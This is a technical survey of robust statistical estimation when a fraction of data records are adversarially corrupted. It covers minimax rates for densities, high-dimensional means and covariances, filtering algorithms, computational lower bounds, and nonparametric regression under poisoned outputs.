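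| Clean class | Clean rate, n = 10,000 | False records tolerated | Clean rate, n = 1,000,000 | False records tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1/2 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 32,000 |
| β = 1 | 0.046 | 460 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| β = 2 | 0.025 | 250 | 0.0040 | 4,000 |
| Parametric | 0.010 | 100 | 0.0010 | 1,000 |

Once ε exceeds the clean rate, the error is of order ε in every row, and the smoothness of the density no longer matters.

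### Losses other than total variation

The lower bound holds for any loss, but the tournament bounds the error only in total variation and equivalent losses. For other losses, the error can scale with a different power of ε, because two distributions that are close in total variation may be far apart in the loss.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this by estimating a curve of smoothness β. The loss is the largest vertical gap between the curve and its estimate. Each record is a complete noisy copy of the curve, and a fraction ε of the copies are false. The contamination term is ε^(2β/(2β+1)). At β = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.046, about 4.6 times ε.

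The exponent comes from a narrow bump that the adversary can hide. A curve of smoothness β can have a bump of height h on an interval of width about h^(1/β). The total variation distance between noisy copies with and without the bump is about the height times the square root of the width, which is h^((2β+1)/(2β)). The adversary can hide the bump if this distance is at most about ε, so the tallest bump it can hide has height about ε^(2β/(2β+1)). To attain this rate, Chen and colleagues break each copy into waves of different widths and positions and take the median size of each wave across copies. They discard waves narrower than a cutoff, and they need to know ε to choose the cutoff.

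*Robust density estimation over star-shaped density classes* (Liu and Neykov, 2025) gives a simple example under L2 loss, the square root of ∫(f̂ − f)². Suppose the analyst knows only that the density never decreases. One candidate is the uniform density on [0, 1]. The other equals 1/2 on the first 2% of the interval, 3/2 on the last 2% and 1 in between. Their total variation distance is 0.01, so a Huber adversary with a budget of 1% can make the two contaminated distributions identical. Because the densities are 0.1 apart in L2 distance, no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.05. In general, the contamination term for this class is of order √ε.

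L^p loss raises the gap between two densities to the power p before integrating, so a larger p gives more weight to tall, narrow errors. In *Robust Density Estimation under Besov IPMs*, Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2020) give an upper bound whose contamination term is ε^(β/(β+1−1/p)). At β = 1, the exponent is 1 for p = 1 and 2/3 for p = 2, and it approaches 1/2 as p grows.

The choice of loss can also change the clean rate. Birgé shows that Hellinger distance behaves like L1 when all densities in the class stay above some positive constant. If the densities can approach zero, the clean rate for densities of limited slope worsens from n^(−1/3) to n^(−1/4), or from 0.046 to 0.1 at 10,000 records.

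### Computing the estimate

The tournament is far too slow to run for most nonparametric classes. By the rough count above, a cover with δ = 0.05 for densities of limited slope has about 3^20, or 3.5 billion, candidates, so the tournament would need about 6 × 10^18 matches.

Uppal and colleagues make the same objection and show that a much simpler method achieves the same total variation rate for smooth densities, up to logarithmic factors. Their estimator writes the density as a sum of wavelets, which are short waves of different widths and positions. It estimates the size of each wavelet by averaging over the records, sets small values at the finer scales to zero and rescales the result. Its computing time is proportional to the number of records.

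Plain averages withstand contamination here because the records are bounded, as in the polling problem. Before the small values are removed, the false records add only a blurred copy of their own distribution to the estimate, with weight ε, which changes the L1 error by order ε. The tournament does not need bounded records.

### Whether the upper and lower bounds match

Chen and colleagues present their rate as minimax optimal for total variation loss. Liu and Neykov object that no equally general lower bound supports this. Their objection concerns the covering term, min over δ of [δ + √(log M(δ)/n)]. If some class is easier to learn from clean data than the size of its cover suggests, the tournament's guarantee is looser than necessary for that class. They do not dispute the ε term, since the modulus for total variation loss is itself of order ε.

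For the matching lower bound, Chen and colleagues rely on Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, and say that it holds "under very mild conditions". For L1 loss, which is equivalent to total variation, Yang and Barron's theorem has three conditions:

- The class is rich, meaning that log M(δ) grows at least as fast as some power of 1/δ.
- The class contains a density that stays above a positive constant, and mixing a fixed share of this density into any other member produces another member of the class.
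- Covers in L1 and in L2 distance need numbers of candidates whose logarithms are of the same order.

Their proof selects many densities that are far apart in L1 and shows that n records do not carry enough information, measured by KL divergence, to identify the true one. Mixing in a density that stays above a positive constant keeps the selected densities away from zero, so their KL divergence is at most a constant times their squared L2 distance. The proof therefore counts densities using L1 distance but bounds information using L2 distance, and it gives the right rate only if the counts under the two distances agree.

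Yang and Barron note that when they do not agree, the lower bound can be as small as the square of the upper bound. For example, an upper bound of 0.05 might come with a lower bound of only 0.0025. All three conditions hold for smooth densities, so the objection does not affect the table above.

Parametric models fail the richness condition. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the size of a cover grows like a power of 1/δ, so its logarithm grows very slowly, and the covering term is of order √(log n/n) instead of the correct 1/√n. At 10,000 records, that is 0.03 instead of 0.01. Chen and colleagues remove the extra factor by counting candidates separately at each distance from the truth. The number of candidates grows only like a power of their distance, while each one's chance of being selected falls exponentially in the square of the distance, so the many distant candidates have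 little effect on the bound. They use this refinement for linear regression with many inputs, only a few of which have any effect.

Liu and Neykov prove a different general result. Their classes are *star-shaped*, meaning they contain a central density and every blend of it with another member. The densities have fixed upper and lower limits, the loss is L2, and the adversary may corrupt up to a third of the sample arbitrarily. They count how many well-separated densities fit near a single one, rather than covering the whole class. This count determines the clean rate for every class of this kind, whether parametric or not.

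Unlike Scheffé's test, theirs divides the records into 3εn groups, compares the likelihoods of two candidates within each group and takes a majority vote. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, there are 300 groups of about 33 records, and the 100 corrupted records can affect at most a third of the groups. The analyst has to know ε, or an upper limit on it, to choose the group size.

The contamination term may differ between this theorem's upper and lower bounds. The upper bound always contains √ε, whereas the lower bound contains the L2 modulus, which can be anywhere between order ε and order √ε. The two match for non-decreasing densities, as the example with the 2% steps shows. For densities of limited slope, the narrow-bump calculation gives a modulus of order ε^(3/4), so at ε = 0.01 the contamination term is about 0.03 in the lower bound and 0.1 in the upper bound.

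## 2016 to 2026: error bounds for parametric models in many dimensions

When each record contains many measurements, false records become hard to recognize. A record from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions typically lies about √100 = 10 from the centre, so a false record at distance 10 is no farther out than a typical genuine one. If an adversary places 5% of the records about 10 from the centre, all in the same direction, the sample mean moves by about 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and discarding the most distant records does not help. In d dimensions, an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the records can shift the mean by about ε√d in this way.

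Lai, Rao and Vempala prove in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016) that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the records, can have an error of order ε√d, as can the coordinate-by-coordinate median. Tukey's median achieves the best possible order of error, √(d/n) + ε, but nobody knows how to compute it quickly. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) calls this "a striking tension between robustness and computational efficiency".

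In 2016, two groups independently found algorithms that avoid the problem and run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. With enough records, the algorithm of Lai and colleagues has an error of order ε√(log d). *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) achieves an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)), which does not depend on the dimension. For ε = 0.05 and 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, these errors are 0.13 and 0.087, while ε√d is 1.6.

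### Spectral filtering

Both algorithms work because false records cannot move the mean far without raising the variance. To shift the mean by δ, a fraction ε of false records must lie on average δ/ε away in the direction of the shift. This adds about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example above, the variance along the line to the false records is 5.7 instead of 1, although each false record has an ordinary length.

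The *filter* of Diakonikolas and colleagues searches for such a direction. It assumes that the clean data are normal with variance 1 in every direction.

1. Discard records that are obviously too far from the others.
2. Compute the sample mean and the sample covariance matrix.
3. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1. This is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which a computer can find quickly.
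4. If the difference is below a threshold of order ε log(1/ε), report the sample mean and stop.
5. Otherwise, measure each record's distance from the sample mean along that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are far more records than a normal distribution would produce, and remove them.
6. Return to step 2 with the remaining records.

In the example, the false records lie about 9.5 from the sample mean along the chosen direction. Only about three clean records in a million lie more than 5 away, so a cutoff of 5 removes all the false records and almost no clean ones. A cleverer adversary would spread the false records over many directions and distances, so the filter may need many rounds and may remove some clean records. But the rule in step 5 ensures that each round removes more false records than clean ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this to show that the filter stops after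 on the order of d rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

The threshold in step 4 determines the final error. If the false records that remain add at most ε log(1/ε) to the variance, then δ²/ε is at most of that order, and δ is at most of order ε√(log(1/ε)). A much lower threshold would not work, because an adversary can also delete genuine records. Deleting the most extreme 5% of a normal distribution lowers its variance from 1 to 0.76, which can hide some of the variance that false records add.

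The guarantee holds under strong contamination and needs about d/ε² records, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 dimensions and ε = 0.05, d/ε² is 40,000. The filter takes ε as an input, but an analyst who does not know ε can run the filter for a range of values and choose among the results with a tournament.

If the covariance is also unknown, a variance of 5.7 might be genuine. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore estimate the covariance first. They subtract records in pairs, which cancels the mean, and then apply a filter to products of coordinates. The filter works because the covariance of a normal distribution determines how much these products should vary. After rescaling the data by the estimated covariance, they estimate the mean as before. The resulting normal distribution is within order ε(log(1/ε))^(3/2) of the clean one in total variation. The method needs about d²/ε² records.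 Up to logarithmic factors, even clean data would require that many for an error of ε.

After limiting the influence of distant records, Lai and colleagues instead use the covariance to split the space into two halves, one with the highest-variance directions and one with the lowest. The false records lie within a distance of order √d, so they add a total variance of at most order εd across all d directions. In the low-variance half, the added variance per direction is then at most of order ε, and the sample mean has an error of order ε. The algorithm repeats this on the high-variance half until one dimension remains, where it takes the median. For 1,024 dimensions, this takes ten rounds. The errors from different rounds are perpendicular, so their squares add, and log₂ d errors of order ε give a total error of order ε√(log d).

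This method also works for non-normal distributions. If the variance is the same in every direction and the fourth moments are bounded, the error is of order ε^(3/4)√(log d), which is within a factor of √(log d) of the lower bound that Lai and colleagues prove.

### Resilience

The exponent 3/4 comes from *resilience*, a property that does not depend on the algorithm. A distribution is resilient if deleting any fraction η of its probability moves its mean by at most a small amount ρ. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant introduced the condition in 2018, and Zhu and colleagues use it to bound the modulus of continuity. Suppose two distributions P0 and P1 have total variation distance 2ε and are both resilient for η = 2ε.

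1. The overlap of the two densities, min(p0, p1), contains probability 1 − 2ε. Dividing it by 1 − 2ε gives a distribution R, the *midpoint*.
2. Deleting a fraction 2ε of P0 produces R, so the means of P0 and R differ by at most ρ.
3. Deleting a fraction 2ε of P1 also produces R, so the means of P1 and R differ by at most ρ.
4. By the triangle inequality, the means of P0 and P1 differ by at most 2ρ.

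The modulus ω(2ε) is therefore at most 2ρ, and so is the error of the minimum distance estimator with unlimited data. The dimension does not appear in this bound because the length of a shift is its size in one direction, so it is enough to limit the tails of the clean distribution in each direction separately.

It remains to calculate ρ. Deleting a fraction η of the probability whose mean is at distance m from the overall mean moves the mean of the rest by ηm/(1 − η), so ρ depends on how large m can be.

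- *Bounded variance.* Suppose the standard deviation is at most 1 in every direction. The deleted part contributes at least ηm² to the variance and the rest contributes at least (1 − η)(ηm/(1 − η))². The two add up to ηm²/(1 − η), which cannot exceed 1, so m is at most √((1 − η)/η) and the shift is at most √(η/(1 − η)). The contamination term is of order √ε.
- *Bounded k-th moments.* If the average of |X − μ|^k is at most 1 in every direction, then ηm^k is at most 1. This gives m ≤ η^(−1/k) and a shift of at most η^(1−1/k)/(1 − η). The contamination term is of order ε^(1−1/k).
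- *Sub-Gaussian tails.* Here the probability of a value more than t from the mean falls at least as fast as that of a normal distribution, roughly like e^(−t²/2). The most extreme fraction η can lie only about √(2 log(1/η)) away, so the contamination term is of order ε√(log(1/ε)).

Zhu and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, so these orders are the best possible. Deleting a fraction ε = 0.05 of a distribution with standard deviation 1 can move its mean by up to √(0.05/0.95) = 0.23. The unavoidable error under Huber contamination is almost the same, at 0.24. It falls to 0.066 when the analyst knows that the clean data are normal.

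The smaller figure depends on knowing that the clean distribution is normal; resilience alone does not explain it. Deleting the top 5% of a standard normal distribution moves its mean by 0.11 and leaves a density that drops abruptly to zero at 1.64. An analyst who knows that the clean distribution is normal can rule out this truncated density, even though it is consistent with sub-Gaussian tails. The exact total variation distance between normal distributions gives a contamination term of order ε, without the logarithm.

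| What the analyst knows about the clean data | Contamination term | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | √ε | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 | 0.032 | 0.0056 |
| Sub-Gaussian tails | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.0026 |
| Normal with known covariance | ε | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The table omits constants, which matter when ε is close to one half. For a normal mean under total variation contamination, the unavoidable error is 1.28 standard deviations at ε = 0.4, 2.33 at 0.49 and 3.09 at 0.499. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) treats contamination levels above 3/8 separately for this reason. It proves a lower bound for every ε below one half when the mean lies in a restricted set, again by combining a sampling term with a contamination term.

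### Replacing total variation on finite samples

Total variation distance is uninformative on finite samples, so Donoho and Liu used a weaker distance to estimate the mean of a normal distribution. In many dimensions, this distance compares two distributions only on events of the form "the record lies beyond t in direction v", for every direction v and threshold t. Zhu and colleagues show that it works for resilient distributions in general. In this distance, a sample of n records in d dimensions is within order √(d/n) of its source distribution, and √(d/n) is 0.01 for a million records in 100 dimensions.

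Two distributions that are close in the weakened distance may not overlap, so they may have no midpoint. Zhu and colleagues replace the midpoint with a "mean cross" argument. In the direction where the two means differ most, suppose P0 has the larger mean. The argument deletes the top ε of P0 and the bottom ε of P1. If the distributions differ by at most ε on every threshold event, what remains of P0 lies at or below what remains of P1, so P0's mean is no longer larger. By resilience, each deletion moved a mean by at most ρ, so the original means were at most 2ρ apart.

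With clean data, this method's error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Sampling error has the same effect as extra contamination, so for bounded variance the error is of order √(ε + √(d/n)). With 100 dimensions, a million records and no contamination, this is 0.1, ten times the usual √(d/n).

A different estimator from the same paper avoids most of this loss. It searches for any data set that has a bounded covariance matrix and differs from the observed one in only a small fraction of its records. The clean sample, minus a few extreme records, meets both conditions, so it shares most of its records with the data set the search finds. Resilience then limits the gap between their means. For bounded variance, the error is of order √ε + √(d log d/n), and the sampling term in the example falls from 0.1 to about 0.02. Zhu and colleagues point out that filtering algorithms perform this kind of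 search, which explains why these algorithms also work on non-normal data.

### Regression and covariance

In linear regression, the learner predicts an outcome Y from a list of inputs X by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. The error here is the typical size of the gap between the learner's predictions and those of the best linear rule, and the typical size is a root mean square. Zhu and colleagues state their bounds for the square of this quantity. They need two conditions on the clean data:

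- In every direction, the fourth moment of the inputs is at most a constant κ⁴ times the square of their second moment.
- The residual, the part of Y that the best linear rule does not explain, has a fourth moment of at most σ⁴.

With enough records, the error is then of order σκ√ε.

The first condition prevents the adversary from erasing an input. Suppose an input is 1 for 1% of clean records and 0 for the rest. An adversary with a 1% budget can delete every record in which it is 1, leaving the learner no information about its coefficient. The coefficient could be arbitrarily large, so the error could be too, even if the outcome contains no noise. This input's fourth moment is 100 times its squared second moment, compared with 3 times for a normally distributed input with mean zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a condition is needed even when inputs are sub-Gaussian, because an input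 that is nearly always zero can still be sub-Gaussian.

If k moments are bounded in the same way, the error is of order ε^(1−2/k). A record affects the estimated coefficients through the product of its inputs and its residual, and this product generally has only half as many bounded moments as its factors. If the inputs and the residual are independent, the product has k bounded moments, and the error improves to ε^(1−1/k). For k = 4 and ε = 0.01, these rates are 0.1 and 0.032. An efficient algorithm from 2018 guaranteed only ε^(1/4), or 0.32, but allowed the residuals to depend on the inputs.

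Covariance estimation also has larger errors under the same moment bound, because a variance is an average of squares and a bound on the data's fourth moments bounds only the second moments of those squares. With bounded fourth moments, Zhu and colleagues estimate the mean with an error of order ε^(3/4), and the variance in each direction with a relative error of order √ε. With sub-Gaussian tails, the errors are of order ε√(log(1/ε)) for the mean and ε log(1/ε) for the variance. The number of records needed grows in proportion to d rather than d², because the error is measured only in the worst single direction.

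The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries of the matrix, is more demanding. Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, study error in this norm for normal data when the analyst knows that the covariance matrix belongs to some star-shaped set. They assume that the variance in every direction lies between two positive constants and that ε is below 1/32. They find that the contamination term is at least of order ε and at most of order ε log(1/ε), which at ε = 0.01 means between 0.01 and 0.046, ignoring constants. The error rate without contamination depends on how many well-separated matrices in the set fit near a single one, as in Liu and Neykov's theorem for densities.

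Restricting the set of possible covariance matrices lowers the clean rate but hardly affects the contamination term. In 100 dimensions, an unrestricted covariance matrix has 5,050 free entries, and with a million records its clean rate is about √(5,050/1,000,000) = 0.07. If the analyst knows that the measurements are independent, only 100 free entries remain and the clean rate falls to 0.01. The contamination term hardly changes because every star-shaped set contains a line segment at least a third as long as the set is wide. Unless the whole set is smaller than ε, the adversary can choose two matrices about ε apart on this segment and make their normal distributions indistinguishable.

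### What efficient algorithms can achieve

For a normal mean with known covariance, the filter's error exceeds the statistical limit by a factor of order √(log(1/ε)), which is 1.7 at ε = 0.05 and 2.6 at 0.001. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do essentially better under total variation contamination. The proof covers *statistical query* algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of functions of a single record. These include filters, moment methods and many kinds of local search. The result needs no unproved assumption, but it does not rule out an efficient algorithm of another type.

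The adversary makes the first few moments of the data look clean. Suppose the true mean is 0.22 in some direction and 0 in all others. With a budget of 5%, the adversary takes the records with the highest values in that direction and moves them to −2.1. The observed mean is now about 0 and the variance about 1 in every direction, so a filter that checks only these two quantities detects nothing and reports a mean of 0. With unlimited computing time, a learner could examine the shape of the data along every direction and reduce the worst-case error to 0.126. But the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d, and checking a direction nearly perpendicular to the altered one gives almost no information about where the altered one lies.

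An algorithm can also check third and higher moments, but an adversary who accepts a smaller shift can match those too. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart describe a filter based on higher moments that reduces the error to order ε. Its running time grows faster than any polynomial and nearly matches their lower bound.

A Huber adversary gains nothing from this strategy of deleting extreme records and adding false ones to restore the variance, because it cannot delete the extreme records. At ε = 0.05, it can keep the observed mean at 0 and the variance at 1 only if the true mean is within 0.051 of zero, which is less than the error of 0.066 that it can force on any learner. Vallinayagam and colleagues note that the number of records that broad families of efficient algorithms need to estimate a normal mean in many dimensions can differ by more than any polynomial factor between Huber and total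 variation contamination.

Efficient algorithms may also need more records, even under Huber contamination. To estimate a covariance matrix to a fixed accuracy in its worst direction, a slow algorithm needs on the order of d records, but the known fast ones need about d². Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that statistical query algorithms cannot avoid this quadratic gap. They find a similar gap for estimating a mean with only k nonzero coordinates, where the number of records needed rises from k log d to about k² log d. With k = 20 and d = 10,000, these expressions equal about 180 and 3,700. On clean data, the fast algorithms for both problems need no more records than the slow ones.

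*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) finds a computational barrier for regression when the adversary changes only the outcomes. Median regression, which minimizes the sum of absolute rather than squared residuals, has an error of order σε, where σ is the size of the noise. To reduce the error to σδ for some δ below ε, a statistical query algorithm with p inputs needs the equivalent of p^(c(ε/δ)²) records, where c is a constant. The exponent grows with the square of the improvement ε/δ, so a polynomial-time algorithm of this kind can improve on σε by at most a constant factor.

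### How far a few records can move an accurate estimate

The bounds so far compare the estimate with the true mean. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, instead compare the estimate from the corrupted data with the one the same method produces from the clean sample. They call the largest possible difference the *empirical sensitivity*. Accuracy bounds give only a loose limit on this difference when the adversary changes few records. For example, changing one of n records moves the median of normal data by only about 1/n, but the usual error bound guarantees only that the two estimates are within order 1/√n of each other.

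Iverson and colleagues prove that low sensitivity and high accuracy conflict. If an estimator of a normal mean achieves the best possible clean rate, √(d/n), its sensitivity is at least of order

ε + √(εd/n).

With 1,000 dimensions, 10,000 records and ε = 0.001, the adversary can change ten records. The bound's first term is 0.001. Its second term, which depends on the dimension, is 0.01 and so makes up most of the bound. The clean rate is 0.32.

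The second term arises even if the adversary only replaces some genuine records with new genuine ones. An accurate estimator must respond to the data, so its estimates vary from sample to sample by order √(d/n). If we divide the sample into 1/ε blocks of εn records and replace each block separately, the Efron–Stein inequality bounds the total variance by half the sum of the average squared changes in the estimate. Since the variance is of order d/n and there are 1/ε blocks, replacing some block must change the estimate by order √(εd/n).

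Proving that the first term is unavoidable requires an attack. Two samples from normal distributions whose means are ε apart can agree on all but a fraction ε of their records, but an accurate estimator must on average give answers about ε apart on the two samples. This argument fails when the adversary can change only a handful of records, because the number of records that differ varies too much by chance. In that case, the adversary shifts εn randomly chosen records by a small constant. The result is almost impossible to distinguish from a much smaller shift of the whole sample, and an accurate estimator must change its answer by about the size of that smaller shift.

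With a small modification by Iverson and colleagues, an estimator from *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but it is too slow to use. The efficient version has a sensitivity of order ε + √(ε√(d/n)), up to logarithms, which is 0.019 in the example instead of 0.011. The same paper gives evidence, based on the limits of low-degree polynomials, that efficient algorithms cannot do better at recovering the average of the clean sample. But an accurate estimator does not have to recover that average, so an efficient method with lower sensitivity might still exist.

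## 2017 to 2026: error bounds for densities and regression functions

Nonparametric estimates rely on nearby records, so an adversary can concentrate its false records around one point. The learner's main defence is the smoothness of the true curve. If the curve cannot change quickly, records from farther away also help estimate its value at that point, and a tall, narrow spike must be false.

### The density at a single point

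*Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* gives the minimax rate for estimating a density at one point x₀ under Huber contamination. For a density of smoothness β, the error is of order

max{ n^(−β/(2β+1)), ε^(β/(β+1)) }.

The clean rate, n^(−β/(2β+1)), is the same as for the whole density in L1. The contamination term depends on β and is larger than the ε that applies in L1.

The contamination term comes from a bump that the adversary can hide. Suppose β = 1 and the density's slope is at most 1. One candidate density is flat near x₀, with height 1, and the other adds a triangular bump of height h centred on x₀ and is very slightly lower elsewhere to keep the total probability at 1. The slope limit forces the triangle's base to be at least 2h wide, so the narrowest such bump has area h², which is also the total variation distance between the candidates. A Huber adversary can make the data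 from them indistinguishable if h² is at most ε/(1 − ε), which allows a bump of height 0.1 at ε = 0.01. The density at x₀ is then either 1 or 1.1, and any estimate misses one of these values by at least 0.05.

For general β, a bump of height h is about h^(1/β) wide and contains a probability of about h^((β+1)/β). Setting this probability equal to ε gives h = ε^(β/(β+1)). At ε = 0.01, the hidden bump is about 0.22 high for β = 1/2, 0.1 for β = 1 and 0.046 for β = 2. In a smoother density, a bump of a given height must be wider, so hiding it takes more false records. Under L1 loss, the error from a bump is its area, which is about ε whatever its shape, so smoothness does not affect the contamination term.

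A simple estimator attains this rate. It takes the share of records that fall in a window of width h around x₀ and divides by h. Its error has three sources:

- sampling noise, of order 1/√(nh);
- variation of the density within the window, of order h^β;
- false records, which add at most about ε/h, because the adversary can put all of them in the window.

With a million clean records and β = 1, the best window is about 0.01 wide and the error is about 0.01. If 1% of the records are false, they can raise the estimate in that window by 0.01/0.01 = 1. Widening the window to 0.1 reduces the damage to 0.1. Widening it further does not help, because the density may already vary by about 0.1 across the window. Although the estimator is a plain average, it needs no trimming because no single record can add more than 1/(nh).

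When each record has d measurements, the contamination term rises to ε^(β/(β+d)), because a bump that is narrow in every direction contains less probability. For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the term is 0.1 with one measurement, 0.22 with two and 0.66 with ten. All these rates assume that most records are genuine and unaltered, so they do not cover attacks with a Wasserstein budget, which can move every record a little.

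### When the false records follow a smooth density

To hide a narrow bump, the adversary has to pack false records into a narrow region. *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* also studies *structured contamination*, in which the false records follow a density that is itself smooth. Let β₁ be the smoothness of this false density and m an upper limit on its height at x₀. The error is then of the order of the largest of three terms:

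- the clean rate, n^(−β/(2β+1));
- ε × min(1, m), the effect of false records at x₀ itself;
- n^(−β₁/(2β₁+1)) × ε^(1/(2β₁+1)), the effect of false records near x₀.

The total effect of contamination is at most of order ε, because a smooth density cannot be very large at any point. Contamination can still have some effect even if the false density is zero at x₀, because any window around x₀ also includes nearby records.

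For example, let n be a million, ε = 0.1, β = 2 and β₁ = 1/2. Ignoring constants, the results are as follows.

| Contamination | Error | Best window width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.063 |
| Smooth, and zero at x₀ | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Arbitrary | 0.22 | 0.46 |

The analyst should narrow the window if the false density is smooth and vanishes at x₀, because a narrower window then takes in fewer false records for each genuine one. If the contamination is arbitrary, the analyst should widen the window so that it holds more genuine records to outweigh the adversary's false ones.

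Structured contamination is a natural assumption when nobody is attacking, but a deliberate attacker has no reason to keep to that structure. For example, a scientist who tests thousands of genes may want to know how the test scores are distributed for genes with no effect. The scores of genes with a real effect contaminate the data, and their density is probably smooth.

### How many false records leave the clean rate intact

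The contamination term exceeds the clean rate at a different level of contamination in each problem. The table compares three problems for a million records. It omits constants and uses β = 1 for the densities.

| Target | Clean rate | Contamination term | False records that leave the clean rate intact | Error with 10,000 false records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density at one point | 0.01 | √ε | 100 | 0.1 |
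| Normal mean, fixed dimension | 0.001 | ε | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Whole density, L1 loss | 0.01 | ε | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The contamination term is ε for both the whole density and the normal mean. Exceeding the clean error takes ten times as many false records for the density only because its clean error is ten times larger. Estimates of the density at one point are more sensitive to contamination than estimates of the whole density. Both have a clean rate of 0.01, but an adversary needs only a hundredth as many false records to exceed it at a single point.

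These counts are even more misleading in high dimensions. With ten measurements per record and smooth contamination, more than 300,000 of a million records can be false without worsening the clean rate for the density at a point. Under arbitrary contamination, only three can be. But the clean rate is 0.32, so the estimate is poor even without false records.

### Regression with false outputs spread evenly

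In regression, each record consists of an input x and an output y, where y is the height of an unknown curve at x plus noise. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Huber's ε-contamination Model* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2018) places the inputs on a regular grid and lets each output be false with probability ε. The adversary chooses the false values, which may differ from one input to another, but cannot choose which outputs are false.

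Their estimator divides the inputs into bins and reports the median output in each bin. For β up to 1 and d inputs, its root-mean-square error over the grid's range is of order

n^(−β/(2β+d)) + ε,

and they prove that no estimator can do better. Smoothness does not appear in the contamination term because the adversary cannot concentrate the false outputs. With 10,000 records, one input and β = 1, there are about 22 bins of 450 records. If ε = 0.05, a typical bin contains 23 false outputs, give or take 5. Each bin is therefore a small version of the problem of estimating a normal mean, and the false outputs shift its median by about 0.066 at worst.

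Capping extreme outputs and then averaging is less effective than taking the median. If the analyst knows only that the curve lies between −10 and 10, the cap has to be a little above 10, say 11. Where the curve is near zero, false outputs at the cap would then move a local average by about 0.05 × 11 = 0.55. The median's shift does not depend on the curve's range.

Using one median per bin does not fully exploit the smoothness of a curve with β above 1. For such curves, Du and colleagues feed the bin medians into an ordinary smoothing method, which treats them as slightly noisy measurements of the curve. The combined method attains the better rate that smooth curves allow on clean data, and its contamination term is still of order ε. In their test on a photograph with some falsified pixels, a standard denoising method left some of the false pixels visible, but taking local medians first removed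 them.

### Regression with concentrated attacks

The results are worse if the adversary can choose which outputs to change. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, consider an adversary who sees the whole data set, including the noise, and changes the outputs of up to q of the n records. The curve has a limited slope, which corresponds to β = 1. Writing ε for q/n, they prove that no estimator can guarantee errors below the following orders:

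- root-mean-square error: n^(−1/(d+2)) + ε^((d+2)/(2(d+1)));
- largest error at any input: n^(−1/(d+2)) + ε^(1/(d+1)).

A hidden bump again explains the exponents. With one input, a bump of height h covers a fraction of about h of the records. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, raising an output by h changes its distribution by about 0.4h in total variation. The adversary can therefore hide the bump by changing a fraction of order h of the outputs under it, or of order h² of all outputs. Setting h² equal to ε gives a bump of height √ε, which is 0.1 at ε = 0.01. This bump covers about a tenth of the inputs, so its root-mean-square size is 0.1 × √0.1 ≈ 0.032. False outputs spread evenly over the inputs would cause an error of only about 0.01.

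The largest error of a regression estimate behaves like the error of a density estimate at a point. With a million records and one input variable, an attacker can change about 100 outputs without worsening the rate it achieves on clean data, compared with about 2,000 for root-mean-square error.

Zhao and Wan first analyse an estimator that applies the penalty from Huber's 1964 paper to the outputs in a window around each input. With a suitably wide window, its largest error has the best possible order, up to logarithmic factors. It does less well on root-mean-square error when many outputs are false. One of their simulations uses a sine curve and 10,000 records, with about 1,000 in each window. If the adversary changes 500 outputs, half around each of two inputs, only a quarter of the outputs in the worst windows are false and the estimate remains good. If it changes 2,000, most of the outputs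 in those windows are false and the estimated curve has two large spikes. Wider windows would remove the spikes but blur the curve everywhere else.

They solve this by replacing the initial estimate with the curve closest to it in average absolute distance, among all curves that obey the slope limit. A tall, narrow spike breaks the slope limit, so the corrected curve has to cut across its base, where the estimates on either side are reliable. Average absolute distance works better than average squared distance because squaring would heavily penalise departures from a tall spike, and the corrected curve would keep part of it. The corrected estimator attains the lower bound for root-mean-square error up to logarithmic factors.

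Zhao and Wan tested the method with up to half of the 10,000 outputs changed to 10 or −10. The corrected estimator performed well whether the false outputs were random, all in one direction or concentrated around two inputs. A trimmed mean failed under the concentrated attack because it discards the same share of outputs in every window. Splitting the data into 20 groups and taking the median of the groups' estimates did no better than ordinary averaging, since one extreme output can distort a group's estimate.

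The correction requires a known slope limit and a lot of computation when there are many inputs. The guarantees also assume that the data cover no part of the input range too sparsely. Where genuine records are rare, a few changes can corrupt all of them, and no useful bound on the largest error is possible.

### Smoothing splines

Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, show that a standard method with no special defence can also tolerate poisoned outputs. A *smoothing spline* is the curve g that minimises

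average squared residual + λ∫(g″)².

The second derivative g″ measures how sharply the curve bends, so a larger λ gives a smoother curve. In effect, the spline averages outputs over a window of width about λ^(1/4). An adversary who changes q of the n outputs can move the spline by about (q/n)/λ^(1/4), which has the same form as the ε/h for a density at a point.

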